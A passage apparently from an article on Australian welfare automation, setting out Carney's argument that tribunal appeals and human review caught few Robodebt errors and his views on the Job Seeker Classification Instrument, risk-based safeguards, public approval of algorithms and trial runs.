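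His main evidence is how rarely people appealed. He counts 794,000 debts, more than some other tallies, and calculates that about 400 of them, or one in every 2,000, reached the tribunal. DHS had not labelled these cases, so people had to find them by searching the files for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. About 210 tribunal decisions went against the method. A right to human review could work very well in all 400 cases and still leave the other debts unchanged.

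Some automated steps also receive no review at all. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument is a formula that decides how much help unemployed people receive and affects what they must do to keep their payments. Its workings are secret, and no official routinely checks the result. The tribunal cannot review the score because it is legally only a step towards a decision, so people's right of appeal does not cover the calculation that affected them. Carney and a colleague, Georgia van Toorn, found that the instrument was once used in NDIS decisions too. The government said in May 2026 that it would replace the instrument.

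Carney is also wary of frameworks that reserve strong safeguards for "high-risk" automation, as Chaney's bill would. With apportionment, an official looking at one fortnight would have seen a possible error of a few dollars and might well have called it low risk, yet the errors affected around 100,000 actual and potential debts. Carney would prefer a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

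Green proposes that the public approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. Carney agrees that public hearings before an independent body would probably give enough protection, but says that Australian governments have never seriously considered them, partly because of the cost and delay. He also doubts that any government would announce a large savings measure early enough for consultation to shape it. As a compromise, he suggests running such a program as a trial first, with the Department of Finance accepting that the savings may shrink. The 2015 pilots did not give this protection because DHS reported on them only after Cabinet had approved the measure.
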